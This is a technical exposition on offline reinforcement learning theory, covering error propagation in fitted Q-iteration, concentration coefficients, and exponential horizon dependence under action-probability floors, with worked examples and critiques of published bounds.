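The sum in φ converges only if κ(m) grows more slowly than γ⁻ᵐ. If κ(m) = gᵐ, then φ = g[(1 − γ)/(1 − γg)]², which is finite only for g < 1/γ. At γ = 0.99, φ rises very steeply near that limit:

| Growth of κ(m) per step | φ at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.5% | 3.9 |
| 0.9% | 85 |
| 1% | 10,100 |
| 1.02% or more | Infinite |

This condition is weaker than the one for C₂, which requires c(m) itself to grow more slowly than γ⁻ᵐ. Because κ(m) ≤ √c(m), this condition holds if c(m) grows more slowly than γ⁻²ᵐ, which is about 2% a step at γ = 0.99.

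Fan and colleagues say that φ is finite whenever the system's top Lyapunov exponent, the growth rate that Munos and Szepesvári relate to c(m), is finite. That condition is too weak, because in the halving map log c(m) grows at a finite rate of log 2 per step, yet φ is infinite for every γ above about 0.71.

Stopping the algorithm early doesn't make a divergent sum finite. Even with a single round, the sum contains γᵐκ(m) for every m, because the learned policy keeps acting and can incur that round's error at any later step.

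### A shorter route

Jiang and Xie give an identity that avoids the products of operators. It compares the actual return J(π) of a policy with the return J_f(π) that a function f predicts, which is the average of f over the first state and π's action there. Let T^π be the Bellman operator with π's own choice of next action in place of the best one. Then

J_f(π) − J(π) = [1/(1 − γ)] Σ dπ(x) [f(x) − (T^π f)(x)],

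where dπ is the discounted occupancy of π. To see why, follow one episode of π. At step t, the Bellman error f − T^π f is on average the predicted value now, minus the reward, minus γ times the predicted value at the next step. If we weight these errors by γᵗ and add them up, each later prediction appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the first prediction and the rewards remain. The sum telescopes in the same way over H decisions, with one Bellman error per decision.

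In the workshop machine example, suppose the estimate for servicing a worn machine on day 3 is 5 instead of 0, and all other regressions are exact. The day-1 estimate is then 23.75. The learned policy makes the right choices on days 1 and 2 but services a worn machine on day 3, so its actual return is 22.5. The day-1 estimate is therefore too high by 1.25, which is the error of 5 multiplied by the 1/4 probability that the machine is worn on day 3 under the learned policy.

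To bound the loss of a learned policy, we apply the identity twice, to the optimal policy and to the learned one. The predicted return of the greedy policy is at least as high as that of the optimal policy, so the loss is at most the sum of the two prediction errors. With H decisions, this gives

If π̂ is the greedy policy for the learned Q-function Q̂, and T is the Bellman optimality operator, then the gap in expected return J between the optimal policy π* and π̂ is bounded by Bellman errors summed over the steps h, with expectations taken under both policies: J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ Σ over h of { E under π* of (TQ̂ₕ₊₁ − Q̂ₕ) + E under π̂ of (Q̂ₕ − TQ̂ₕ₊₁) }.

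The differences inside the expectations are the errors of the H regressions. If ε bounds their root mean square under each step's data, and C bounds the density ratio of both policies at every step, then each expectation is at most √C · ε, so the loss is at most 2H√C · ε. The proof changes distributions only once for each error term, so the ratios for different steps add rather than multiply.

In the workshop example, 7% of the day-3 records show a worn machine in service, so the root mean squared error that day is 5√0.07 = 1.32. The ratio for the learned policy is 0.25/0.07 = 3.6. The bound on its prediction error is √3.6 × 1.32 = 2.5, twice the actual value, because the proof replaces a mean error with a root mean square.

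The discounted version doesn't apply directly to the last estimate of fitted Q-iteration. It needs Q̂ to be close to its own backup, while the last regression only brings Q̂ close to the backup of the previous estimate. This is why Fan and colleagues need the longer argument. Jiang and Xie use the short one for Bellman residual minimisation, which looks for a function with a small Bellman error in a single step. To remove the variance of the targets from the squared error, the method subtracts the smallest squared error that any function in the class achieves on the same targets. Under Bellman completeness this estimates the Bellman error correctly, and for a class of |F| functions the error in the predicted return is, up to a constant, at most

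[V/(1 − γ)] · √( C(π) log(|F|/δ) / n )

with probability 1 − δ. For a fixed accuracy and reward scale, the number of records grows as C(π)/(1 − γ)⁴. That is polynomial in the effective horizon if C(π) is.

Any exponential growth in these bounds comes from the coefficient C, because the formulas are otherwise polynomial in H. In the 30-day workshop with an evenly spread log, C is at most 4, so the multiplier 2H√C is at most 120. In the binary tree with only 20 decisions, C is at least 2²⁰, so the multiplier is at least 40,960. The theorems apply to both problems, so assuming a finite coefficient doesn't rule out exponential dependence on the horizon.

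### Records that depend on each other

Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Independence Assumption*, replace the independent draws with τ-mixing data. The coefficient τ(k) measures how much knowing the past changes the expected value of a function of the data k records later, for functions with a slope of at most 1. They assume τ(k) shrinks exponentially with k.

The dependence affects only the regressions. Fan and colleagues' propagation theorem then applies unchanged to the error bounds for each round, with the same all-policy coefficient. For smoothness s and dimension d, the statistical error falls as n^(−s/(2s+2d)), compared with n^(−s/(2s+d)) for independent records. In the earlier example with s = 2 and d = 20, the exponent changes from −1/12 to −1/22, so halving the error would take about four million times as many records instead of 4,096 times as many.

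The slower rate may be partly an artifact of the proof. With exponential mixing, n dependent records carry about as much information as n/log n independent ones, by the paper's estimate, and this logarithmic loss wouldn't change the exponent. The exponent changes because the dependent-data bound contains the square of the logarithm of the class size. The theorem is an upper bound, so it doesn't establish that dependent data are this much worse.

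It also assumes that the noise in the targets is independent of the state and action. This fails even in the workshop example, where running a sound machine on day 2 gives a target of 20 or 14, depending on whether it wears out, while running a worn machine always gives the same target.

Halgryn and colleagues measured dependence between records in three standard test environments: balancing a pole, crossing a frozen lake on a grid and landing a spacecraft. Records from trained policies were clearly dependent at short distances in all three, and in the pole task the dependence faded slowly. In the training batches, which were drawn as contiguous blocks of records, it faded roughly exponentially, as the theorem assumes. The theory covers samplers that keep records in time order and never repeat one, which excludes the usual method of drawing with replacement.

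### A fixed number of decisions

With at most H decisions per episode, the sum over m stops. Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, works this out for a method that learns the value of each state and uses a predictive model to choose actions. The state includes the number of decisions left. In the version with root-mean-square ratios, the multiplier of the largest error is

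2 Σ min(m, K) γᵐ κ(m), summed from m = 1 to H − 1,

with κ(m) now computed for states. It is the same count as in Fan and colleagues' proof, cut off at the end of the episode. Only the last H − 1 rounds matter, because an older error would have to travel past the final decision to affect the policy. After H − 1 rounds the starting estimate has no effect either, so the algorithmic error is exactly zero.

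Each round's error has more sources here than in deep Q-learning. The targets come from actions the behaviour policy took, so their average is the value of following that policy, which can be lower than the value of the best action. Kolomeytsev splits the error into six parts: fitting, reuse of stored transitions, construction of targets, replay, choice of actions and exploration. The same multiplier applies to their sum, so poor coverage magnifies error from a flawed predictive model as much as error from too few records.

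The paper also calculates how small the multiplier can be. In a chain with one state for each number of decisions left, H = 100 and γ close to 1, a data distribution that covers all levels evenly puts 1% of the records at each level. Then κ(m) = √100 = 10, and the sum is about 10 × 4,950 = 49,500. Sampling each level separately makes every ratio 1 and reduces the sum to 4,950. In general, the sum grows as H^(5/2) with shared data and as H² with separate samples, as long as (1 − γ)H stays bounded. No shared distribution gives a lower order than H^(5/2) if episodes have a fixed minimum chance of lasting to the end. If the largest ratio is used instead of the root mean square, the sum for shared data grows as H³.

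Separate sampling requires more data, because n records for each level add up to about Hn per round. If the total is fixed, each level gets only 1/H of it. If regression errors fall as 1/√n with the same constant in both cases, they become √H times as large, which cancels the gain from sampling separately.

With a fixed discount factor, the weights mγᵐ eventually shrink as m grows. The sum for the chain then stays bounded as H grows if the data concentrate on the levels with most of the weight, but it grows as √H if the data are spread evenly.

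These polynomial rates hold for a chain, where every policy passes through the same states. In the binary tree, κ(m) is at least 2^(m/2) for any data distribution, so the sum grows exponentially with H even though it has only H − 1 terms.

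## Why does a floor on action probabilities give an exponential bound?

Some analyses use no concentration coefficient and assume nothing about states. They require only that the behaviour policy takes every action with probability at least 1/L in every situation. This floor gives every sequence of actions some chance of appearing in the log, but the share of episodes that follow a given sequence for t steps can be as small as 1/Lᵗ, which is why the bounds grow exponentially.

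Murphy (2005) proved the first bound of this kind for fitted Q-iteration in *A Generalization Error for Q-Learning*. Murphy intended it for clinical trials that randomly assign a new treatment each time a patient relapses. These trials have about three to five decisions, and their designers choose the treatment probabilities, so they know L, whereas they would not know a concentration coefficient. If one of two treatments is chosen by coin toss, L = 2. L is always at least the number of actions, because the probabilities add up to 1.

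Murphy's proof doesn't need the Markov property either. A state can be the patient's whole history, including all earlier treatments, and covering such states is the same as covering trajectories.

In the workshop, the original operator never serviced a sound machine, so no finite L exists for that log. If the operator instead tossed a coin every morning to decide whether to run or service the machine, L would be 2.

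### From wrong estimates to lost reward

The derivation starts from the earlier identity for how far a policy's return falls short of the optimal return. It is called the performance-difference identity, and Murphy credits it to Kakade (2003). Let V*ₜ(s) be the largest value of Q*ₜ(s, a) over all actions a. For any policy π,

J(π*) − J(π) = Σ E under π of [ V*ₜ(sₜ) − Q*ₜ(sₜ, aₜ) ], summed from t = 1 to H.

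The sum telescopes like the earlier sum for Bellman errors, because Q*ₜ(sₜ, aₜ) equals, on average, the reward at step t plus V*ₜ₊₁ at the next state. For the coin-tossing operator, the three days contribute 3.25, 2.88 and 4.06, which add up to 10.19, the difference between the optimal return of 23.5 and the operator's 13.31.

In any state, the gap of the learned policy π̂ is at most twice the largest estimation error over the actions in that state. Regression instead controls Δₜ, the root mean squared difference between Q̂ₜ and Q*ₜ over the logged data for step t. Two changes turn Δₜ into a bound on the gap.

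The first change replaces the worst action with an average over the behaviour policy's actions. The behaviour policy takes the worst action with probability at least 1/L, so the squared error at that action is at most L times the average squared error in that state.

The second change replaces the learned policy's states with states from the log. The transition probabilities cancel in the ratio of a history's probabilities under the two policies, so only the first t − 1 actions matter. The behaviour policy takes each of these actions with probability at least 1/L, so a history is at most Lᵗ⁻¹ times as probable under the learned policy as in the log.

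Together the changes multiply the mean squared error by at most Lᵗ, and its square root by L^(t/2). This gives Murphy's inequality:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 Σ L^(t/2) Δₜ, summed from t = 1 to H.

This step alone already makes the bound exponential. Even if every Q-function had the same error Δ, the last term would be 2L^(H/2)Δ.

Murphy also points out that the inequality holds in only one direction. If an estimate is too high by the same amount for every action in a state, the learned policy chooses the same action as it would without the error, but Δₜ can be large. The loss depends only on differences between actions, while the regression fits the whole function.

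The floor does not constrain the first state of an episode, because no action precedes it. If the first states of new patients are distributed differently from those in the trial, Murphy multiplies the bound by M, the largest density ratio between the two distributions. The examples here use the same distribution for both, so M = 1.

### How regression errors accumulate

Each Δₜ includes errors from later steps, because the regression at step t uses Q̂ₜ₊₁ in its targets. Let eₜ² be the mean squared error of Q̂ₜ on these targets under the data distribution, minus the smallest error that the function class can achieve. Under Bellman completeness, the class contains the backup TQ̂ₜ₊₁, which minimizes this error, so eₜ is the root mean squared distance between Q̂ₜ and the backup.

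The difference between Q̂ₜ and Q*ₜ has two parts. The first is the regression error eₜ. The second is the difference between the backups of Q̂ₜ₊₁ and Q*ₜ₊₁. Each backup takes a maximum over next actions, and the two maxima differ by at most the largest error over those actions. Replacing this largest error by an average under the data costs a factor of √L in root-mean-square error. Changing the distribution of next states costs nothing, since the log consists of whole episodes and the next states are the states recorded at step t + 1. Therefore

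Δₜ ≤ eₜ + √L · Δₜ₊₁.

Using this inequality repeatedly gives Δₜ ≤ Σ L^((j−t)/2) eⱼ, summed from j = t to H. We can insert this into Murphy's inequality. The factor L^(t/2) from changing policies and the factor L^((j−t)/2) from later regressions multiply to L^(j/2), whatever t is. The error eⱼ appears once for each t from 1 to j, so

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 Σ j · L^(j/2) · eⱼ, summed from j = 1 to H.

For L = 2 and H = 10, the factor L^(j/2) reaches 2⁵ = 32 at the last step. If all ten errors equal e, the whole bound is about 1,670e.

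With completeness, we can avoid the factor j by using the earlier inequality, which adds up Bellman errors under the optimal and the learned policy and counts each error only once. At step j, each policy's density ratio to the data is at most Lʲ, so the loss is at most 2 Σ L^(j/2) eⱼ, or about 212e in the example. This bound still contains the exponential factor L^(j/2).

### The cost of dropping completeness

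Without completeness, the backup of Q̂ₜ₊₁ may lie outside the function class. Suppose that the class is only realizable, so it contains Q*ₜ, and let k = √L · Δₜ₊₁, which bounds the distance from the backup to Q*ₜ. The regression looks for the function closest to the backup, and Q*ₜ is one of the candidates. The fitted function is therefore at most k + eₜ from the backup. Going from Q̂ₜ to the backup and from there to Q*ₜ gives

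Δₜ ≤ eₜ + 2√L · Δₜ₊₁.

The doubling can really happen. If the class consists of Q*ₜ and one other function, and the backup lies halfway between them, the regression may choose the wrong one and end up twice as far from Q*ₜ as the backup is. After H steps, repeated doubling makes the bound

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 Σ (2ʲ − 1) · L^(j/2) · eⱼ.

With L = 2, H = 10 and equal errors, this is about 101,000e, which is 60 times the step-by-step bound with completeness.

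The factor doesn't double if the function class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Linear combinations of fixed features form such a class. Replacing two points with their nearest points in a convex set never increases the distance between them, so the factor per step is √L. Networks of a fixed size don't generally form a convex class, so this argument gives 2√L for deep Q-learning.

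### Murphy's theorem in numbers

Murphy's proof has a factor of 16L per step for the squared error, or 4√L for its square root. The factor of 4√L is larger than 2√L because the proof compares the learned functions with arbitrary functions in the class, which requires extra inequalities. Goldberg and Kosorok obtained a tighter bound in *Q-learning with censored data* (2012) by comparing only with the optimal Q-function.

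For a finite number of functions, Murphy gives an explicit sample size. Let F be the set of differences between the best next value and the current value that the classes allow, and let B′ be the largest absolute value of these differences. If the classes contain the optimal Q-functions, the loss is at most 12M√L · ε with probability 1 − δ when the number of episodes is

n = [(3B′)² (16L)^(2(H+1)) / (2ε⁴)] · ln(2H|F|/δ).

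With L = 2 and three decisions, the factor (16L)^(2(H+1)) is 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. With ten decisions, it is 2¹¹⁰, or about 10³³. For a fixed horizon, the number of episodes grows only polynomially in 1/ε, but it is already impractical for the trials that motivated the theorem.

Much of this comes from how slowly the proof's error bound shrinks with n. Murphy's bound on the difference between training and true squared error shrinks as 1/√n. Taking the square root leaves an error that shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so offsetting a multiplier of C requires C⁴ times as many episodes. If the regression errors fell as 1/√n and the class were complete, the multiplier of 212 would require about 45,000 times as many episodes. For three decisions, the multiplier is 12.5 and the factor is about 156.

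Murphy suggested using the theorem to choose between function classes. *Q-learning with censored data* reports that its own bound is too loose for this purpose.

### The bound in *Lifting the Veil*

Lin and colleagues also assume the floor, along with rewards of at most U in absolute value. Their bound doesn't require the class to contain the optimal Q-functions. For function classes with k adjustable parameters, the expected loss is at most

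c₁ Σ Σ (3L)^(j−t) · ηⱼ, summed over t from 1 to H and j from t to H, with

ηⱼ² = aⱼ² + k log(2n)/n.

Here aⱼ is the smallest root mean squared distance between Q*ⱼ and a function in the class, k is the larger of the parameter counts at steps j and j + 1, and c₁ is a constant. A larger class reduces aⱼ but increases the second term. When a linear class contains Q*ⱼ, the error falls as 1/√n up to logarithmic factors, which improves on Murphy's rate of n^(−1/4).

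The horizon appears in the powers of 3L. With L = 2 and H = 10, the largest power is 6⁹, or about 10 million. The table compares the factor on the regression error at step 10 under each argument.

| Argument | Factor per earlier regression | Multiplier of the step-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness, Bellman errors added directly | None | 64 |
| Completeness, one regression at a time | √L = 1.4 | 640 |
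| Realizability, any class | 2√L = 2.8 | 65,472 |
| Murphy | 4√L = 5.7 | About 32 million |
| Lin and colleagues | 3L = 6 | About 12 million × c₁ |

The derivation above gives a factor of 2√L per step, but it doesn't produce the 3 in the published bound. One standard way to get a 3 is to split the error into three parts and use the inequality (x + y + z)² ≤ 3(x² + y² + z²). For a convex class, this would give a factor of 3L for the squared error and therefore √(3L) for its root, but the theorem has 3L outside the root. Over nine steps with L = 2, a factor of √(3L) would give about 3,200, while 3L gives about 10 million. Since 3L is larger than 2√L for every possible L, the published growth rate is valid but loose.

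The constant is a more serious problem. Lin and colleagues state that c₁ depends only on U, but a problem with one decision shows that it must also depend on L. Suppose there are L actions and the behaviour policy chooses uniformly among them. The first action earns 0 and the others earn 1. The class contains one function, which assigns 2 to the first action and 1 to the rest. The learned policy therefore takes the first action and earns 1 less than the best policy. The root mean squared error is 2/√L, so with unlimited data the theorem would limit the loss to 2c₁/√L. If c₁ didn't depend on L, this limit would be below the actual loss of 1 for large L. An extra factor of √L, from replacing the worst action by an average, fixes this example and also makes the powers of 3L large enough at every later step.

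The paper also states that the optimal Q-functions never exceed 2U, and therefore uses function classes with that limit. Rewards can add up over all remaining steps, so the correct limit is HU. In the workshop, U is 10 and the optimal value on day 1 is 23.5, which exceeds 2U = 20. Raising the limit to HU adds only polynomial factors of H.

The closed form of the double sum contains an error as well. For x = 3L, the paper prints

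H/(1 − x) − x(1 − xᴴ)/(1 − x),

but the second denominator should be (1 − x)². With x = 6 and H = 10, the printed expression equals −72,559,412, which can't bound a loss. The correct value is 14,511,880. The same expression appears in a later corollary with a further sum over t in front of it, which would multiply the result by H again. None of these corrections removes the exponential growth.

### Better networks leave the horizon factor unchanged

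The main purpose of Lin and colleagues' paper is to show when deep networks need less data than shallow ones. Their first case divides the space of states and actions into Nᵈ small cubes, where d is the number of coordinates. The optimal Q-functions are constant on each cube and zero on most of them. A network with two hidden layers and on the order of Nᵈ parameters can fit such a function almost exactly, and the resulting loss is proportional to

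√( Nᵈ log N · log n / n )

times the double sum. In their second case the Q-functions are smooth within each cube, with smoothness r, and the error falls roughly as n^(−r/(2r+d)). Both theorems contain the same powers of 3L as the general bound, because depth helps each regression fit its target and has no effect on how errors pass between regressions.

The slower the regression rate, the more episodes are needed to offset the horizon factor. At the earlier rate of n^(−1/12), for r = 2 and d = 20, offsetting a multiplier of just 32 takes 32¹² (about 10¹⁸) times as many episodes.

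These theorems also assume something about states, through a condition that compares the data with the uniform distribution over the cube of states and actions. Taken literally, this condition conflicts with the floor, because a floor of 1/L allows at most L actions, and a finite set of actions has no density on a continuous cube. Giving each action its own network, as Fan and colleagues do, would resolve the conflict.

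The same floor gives an even larger constant for another method. In *Kernel-Based Distributed Q-Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) study treatment decisions using kernel ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of similarity functions centred on the data points. They start from an inequality like Murphy's and prove that replacing a maximum by an average introduces the same factor of √L. Their per-step factor is 2√L, but the 2 has a different source. It bounds the factor by which averages over the sample and over the whole distribution can differ, which approaches 1 as the data grow.

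Wang and colleagues' final constant also contains a product of powers of 2√L with exponents 0, 1, 2 and so on. For L = 2 and H = 10, these exponents add up to 36, which gives a factor of 2⁵⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁶. The total exponent grows as H², so the constant grows faster than exponentially, although they describe it as exponential. The product comes from bounding how large the estimated Q-functions can become, because kernel ridge regression doesn't bound its output. Cutting off each estimate at the largest possible return would make this part of the argument unnecessary.

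### What the floor implies about coverage

Lin and colleagues describe their assumption as essentially looser than a concentration coefficient. For a log of whole episodes with a fixed horizon, however, the two conditions hold in exactly the same problems. Let 1/L be the lowest action probability, and let C be the largest step-by-step density ratio between any policy and the log. Then

L ≤ C ≤ Lᴴ.

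The lower bound on the coefficient comes from a policy that copies the behaviour policy up to some state and then takes the rarest action there. The upper bound comes from multiplying the ratios for H actions. Together, the bounds show that the coefficient is finite exactly when there is a floor. However, problems with the same L can have any coefficient in a range that widens exponentially with the horizon.

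The coin-tossing workshop is near the bottom of this range. By day 30, the floor allows a density ratio of up to 2³⁰, about a billion, but the actual ratio approaches 6 and never exceeds it. This is because a policy that always runs the machine makes it worn with probability close to 1, while the machine is worn in about a third of the log's records and running in half of those. The root-mean-square multiplier is at most 2.4, compared with 32,768 from the floor alone. The tree that Chen and Jiang use is at the top of the range, since uniformly random turns satisfy the floor with L = 2 and the coefficient is 2ᴴ.

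Discounted problems need a slightly different comparison, because an analysis usually has one data distribution for all steps. Suppose that this is the behaviour policy's stationary distribution, which stays the same when the process takes another step under that policy. If episodes start from it too, m steps under other policies can increase the probability of a state by at most a factor of Lᵐ. The floor therefore gives c(m) ≤ Lᵐ, and the discounted average from the earlier analysis satisfies

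C₂ ≤ (1 − γ)² Σ m γᵐ⁻¹ Lᵐ = L · [(1 − γ)/(1 − γL)]²

when γL is below 1. When γL is 1 or more, the sum on the right is infinite and the floor gives no guarantee that C₂ is finite.

This threshold is very restrictive. With at least two actions, L is at least 2, so γ must be below one half and the effective horizon is less than two decisions. The root-mean-square version that Fan and colleagues use is slightly less restrictive because it satisfies κ(m) ≤ L^(m/2), so its average is finite when γ√L is below 1. For L = 2, this allows γ up to about 0.71, or an effective horizon of 3.4 decisions. At γ = 0.99, it would require L below 1.02, which is impossible with two or more actions.

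A small change to the halving map shows that the floor alone can't give a better threshold. Let the state s be a number between 0 and 1, let the action a be 0 or 1, and let the next state be (s + a)/2. In binary, each action becomes the first digit of the new state and shifts the other digits one place to the right. If a policy chooses each action with probability 1/2, the digits are random, so the uniform distribution is stationary. A policy that always chooses 0 gives the original halving map, so c(m) = 2ᵐ = Lᵐ.

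The workshop's coefficient is again much smaller than the bound the floor gives. In the long run, the coin-tossing operator has a sound machine two thirds of the time and a worn one a third of the time. No state can therefore be more than three times as probable as in the data, so C₂ is at most 3 even at γ = 0.99. Lin and colleagues object that Fan and colleagues' analysis needs strict restrictions on the discount factor. It does if the floor is the only available information, but an environment whose paths merge quickly can satisfy the coefficient condition for any γ below 1.

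### How the authors explain the growth

Murphy expected the exponential dependence on the horizon because earlier bounds for methods that search directly over policies, by Kearns, Mansour and Ng and by Peshkin and Shelton, also had it. Lin and colleagues attribute the growth in their bound mainly to their weak assumptions, and call for more suitable ones drawn from real applications. The derivation supports this explanation for the powers of L, but the extra factors of 2, 3 or 4 per step come from a lack of completeness or from loose inequalities. The derivation does not show whether another method could do better under the same assumptions.

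Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation and conclude that their analysis suits only short horizons. Their lung-cancer simulation has a short horizon, with one to three rounds of treatment per patient. They expect a concentration or margin condition to improve the constant, but consider both hard to satisfy for treatment data. A margin condition limits how often two actions have nearly the same value, so small errors change fewer decisions and the loss falls faster as the estimates improve. But it doesn't limit how much more often a state occurs under the learned policy than in the log, so it doesn't remove the cause of the factor L^(t/2).

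## When is the exponential cost real, and when is it only in the proof?

The exponential dependence on the horizon is real when only one sequence of actions leads to the states that matter, because almost no logged episode then reaches them. It comes only from the proof when many sequences lead to the same states but the proof treats each sequence separately. Both situations can have the same floor on action probabilities, so the floor alone isn't enough to determine which one applies.

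### One state and two actions

Jiang and Xie give a simple example of an avoidable exponential dependence on the horizon. The environment has one state and two actions, both of which lead back to that state. The behaviour policy tosses a fair coin, and the target policy always takes the first action.

The method that runs into trouble here is importance sampling, which estimates the return of a target policy π by reweighting logged episodes. Let b(a | s) be the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s, and let Gᵢ be the return of the ith of n episodes. The estimate is

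Ĵ(π) = (1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ, where wᵢ is the product of π(aₜ | sₜ)/b(aₜ | sₜ) over the H decisions in episode i.

The weight wᵢ is the density ratio of the whole episode. The estimate is correct on average if the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the target policy might take. It needs no function class and doesn't rely on the Markov property. If no action ratio exceeds L and returns lie between 0 and V, the error is at most of the order of

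V √( Lᴴ log(1/δ) / n )

with probability 1 − δ, once n is large enough for the square root to be small. The bound contains Lᴴ and not its square because the weights average 1, and the mean square of such a weight can't exceed its maximum.

With 20 decisions, the weight in the example is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 if the coin chose the first action every time, and zero otherwise. A log of 10,000 episodes has a 99% chance of containing no such episode, in which case the weighted estimate is 0 whatever the rewards are. But the state-action density ratio is only 1/0.5 = 2, and the same log contains about 100,000 records of each action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, we can estimate the return by averaging the rewards for the first action and multiplying by 20, with a standard error of at most about 0.03.

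*From OPE to Uniform OPE* (Wang, 2021) gives a version of importance sampling that weights each reward only by the action ratios up to that step. This helps with early rewards, but the last reward is still weighted by all H ratios. Even small differences between the policies compound. If the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the target policy takes the first with probability 0.6, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8. The mean square of the weight is then 1.04ᴴ, which is about 2.2 for 20 decisions and 2,550 for 200. Jiang and Xie note that the product stays bounded if no action ratio exceeds 1 by more than a constant divided by H, but this allows only target policies very close to the behaviour policy.

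### How paths share data

Averaging works in the one-state example because the Markov property lets us pool all records of the same action in the same state, whatever came before.

The same applies in the workshop. Suppose each episode lasts 30 days, and we want to use the coin-tossing operator's records to estimate the return from always running the machine. Importance sampling can use only the episodes in which the operator ran the machine every day, about one in a billion. But a record of running a worn machine on day 20 is equally informative whatever the operator did on the first 19 days. About a sixth of the day-20 records show a worn machine being run, so 10,000 episodes supply about 1,700 such records.

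Trajectory coverage bounds the density ratio of whole episodes, and state-action coverage bounds the ratio for each pair at each step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, point out that the first bound can be exponentially larger than the second, as it is here (2³⁰ against about 6). Wang describes an estimator that uses this by computing the target policy's state probabilities one step at a time, with a single action ratio per step. The number of episodes it needs grows as H³.

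### A lock that ends at the first mistake

A combination lock has H states in a row. In each state, one action leads to the next state, and any other action leads to a dead state where nothing more happens. The only reward comes after the last correct action.

With two actions and uniform data, an episode enters the whole code with probability 2⁻ᴴ, or about one in a million for H = 20. Among 10,000 episodes, the best one typically gets about 13 actions into the code, so the data contain nothing about the rest. No algorithm can learn the rest from this data, and learning the last actions takes about 2ᴴ episodes. The Markov property doesn't help because only one path leads to each state of the lock. The density ratio for the last state-action pair is therefore 2ᴴ, the same as for the whole episode.

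The lock is hard only because the data come from a fixed policy that starts at the beginning. A learner that could choose its own actions would need at most 20 failed attempts, since each failure reveals the correct action in one more state. Offline learning would also be easy if someone could set the lock to any state and record what each action does. With equal numbers of records for all 42 state-action pairs, the concentration coefficient is 42, but in Chen and Jiang's tree, no data distribution brings the coefficient below 2ᴴ.

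In *Exploiting Action Impact Regularity and Exogenous State Variables for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wright and White (2021) observe that exponential lower bounds rely on environments where different actions lead to different futures. If a wrong action left the lock where it was instead of ending the attempt, a random policy would finish the 20-action code within 40 decisions more than half the time.

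### How many episodes any method needs

Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, turn the lock into a general lower bound. The learner may choose the behaviour policy, but has to do so before seeing any data from the environment. With S states and A actions, finding a policy within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ can take on the order of

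A^min(S−1, H) · ln(1/δ)/ε²

episodes. For two actions, 20 decisions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the explicit constant in the proof gives about 21 million.

The proof fits the lock to the chosen behaviour policy by making the correct action in each state the one that the policy takes least often, which has probability at most 1/A. The final reward has mean 2ε or −2ε and variance 1. A policy that collects this reward with probability p loses 2ε(1 − p) compared with the best policy if the mean is positive, and 2εp if it is negative. No policy loses less than ε in both cases, so the learner must determine the sign to guarantee a loss below ε. Only episodes that reach the final reward give information about the sign, and on average they make up at most 1/Aᴴ of the log.

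The number of states appears in the exponent because the lock needs a new state for each correct action. If the rules are the same at every step, removing the loops from a path to any state leaves at most S − 1 actions. Xiao and colleagues prove a nearly matching upper bound for a simple method that estimates the transition probabilities by counting and then solves the estimated problem. With uniform data, the number of episodes it needs grows no faster than A^(min(H, S)+2), apart from polynomial and logarithmic factors. For the two-state workshop, the exponent is therefore at most 4, even over 30 days.

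If the behaviour policy isn't uniform and its rarest action has probability 1/L in every state, the base of the exponential in the lower bound rises from A to L. When there are more than H states, this lower bound can be compared with the upper bounds that assume a floor on action probabilities. If regression errors fall as 1/√n, the number of episodes needed grows as the square of the multiplier in those upper bounds. Murphy's theorem gives the number of episodes directly.

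| Result | Growth in episodes per extra decision | For L = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any method | L | 2 |
| Upper bound with completeness | L | 2 |
| Upper bound with realizability only | 4L | 8 |
| Lin and colleagues | 9L² | 36 |
| Murphy | 256L² | 1,024 |

With completeness, the upper bound grows at the same rate as the lower bound, so no method can remove the factor Lᴴ when a floor is the only assumption about the data. The lower bound doesn't explain the larger factors in the other rows. A learner can store the lock's values in a table, and the class of all tables is always complete, so the lock doesn't show whether incompleteness makes learning harder.

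Discounting doesn't remove the exponential growth either. In the discounted version, the horizon in the exponent is roughly the number of steps discounting takes to shrink a reward of 1 to 2ε. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the exponent can reach 230. If the goal is the long-run average reward, no finite number of episodes is enough, because a reward that takes arbitrarily long to reach can still determine the average.

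Xiao and colleagues prove the same exponential bound even when the behaviour policy is known to be within 2ε of the best and the learner wants to get within ε. In the lock, the final reward is worth only 2ε, so a policy that almost never enters the code is already within 2ε of the best. A policy can therefore earn nearly as much as the best one without visiting the states needed to improve on it. The theorem doesn't apply to data that cover the best policy's own states and actions.

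### When the state is the whole history

The amount of data that different paths can share depends on how we define the state. In the one-state example, we could define the state as the list of all earlier actions. The environment would behave as before, but only one path would lead to each state, and the density ratio at the 20th decision would rise from 2 to 2²⁰.

In a partially observed problem, the learner may have to use the full history as the state. If the operator can't see the wear and knows only how much the machine produced each day, the latest output isn't a Markov state, but the full history of outputs and actions is. Zhang and Jiang show in *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions* that the resulting density ratio is the product of all earlier action ratios, exactly as in importance sampling. Covering the states therefore means covering the trajectories.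 Wang's slides cite a result by Jiang and Li (2016) that no estimator can avoid exponential dependence on H in general when the state is the entire history.

Text generation has the same structure. The actions are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the state is the text so far. Jia and colleagues note that the last state contains the whole trajectory, so state-action coverage offers no advantage. If each of 500 tokens can be 1.1 times as probable under the new model as under the old one, the ratio for the whole text can reach 1.1⁵⁰⁰, about 5 × 10²⁰.

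Zhang and Jiang propose conditions that use the hidden state to avoid the product of action ratios. They estimate the return of a target policy that depends only on the current observation. They build on Uehara and colleagues, who use a function of future observations and actions whose average under the behaviour policy, starting from any hidden state, equals the target policy's value in that state. A learner can fit such a function without seeing the hidden state. One such function is the total future reward multiplied by the remaining action ratios, but it can be exponentially large.

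Outcome coverage guarantees that a smaller function exists. For a future f, let u(f) be the vector of its probabilities from each hidden state under the behaviour policy, and let p(f) be u(f) divided by the sum of its entries. Let R(f) be the total reward in f, V the vector of the target policy's values in the hidden states, and

M = Σ R(f) u(f) p(f)ᵀ, summed over all futures f.

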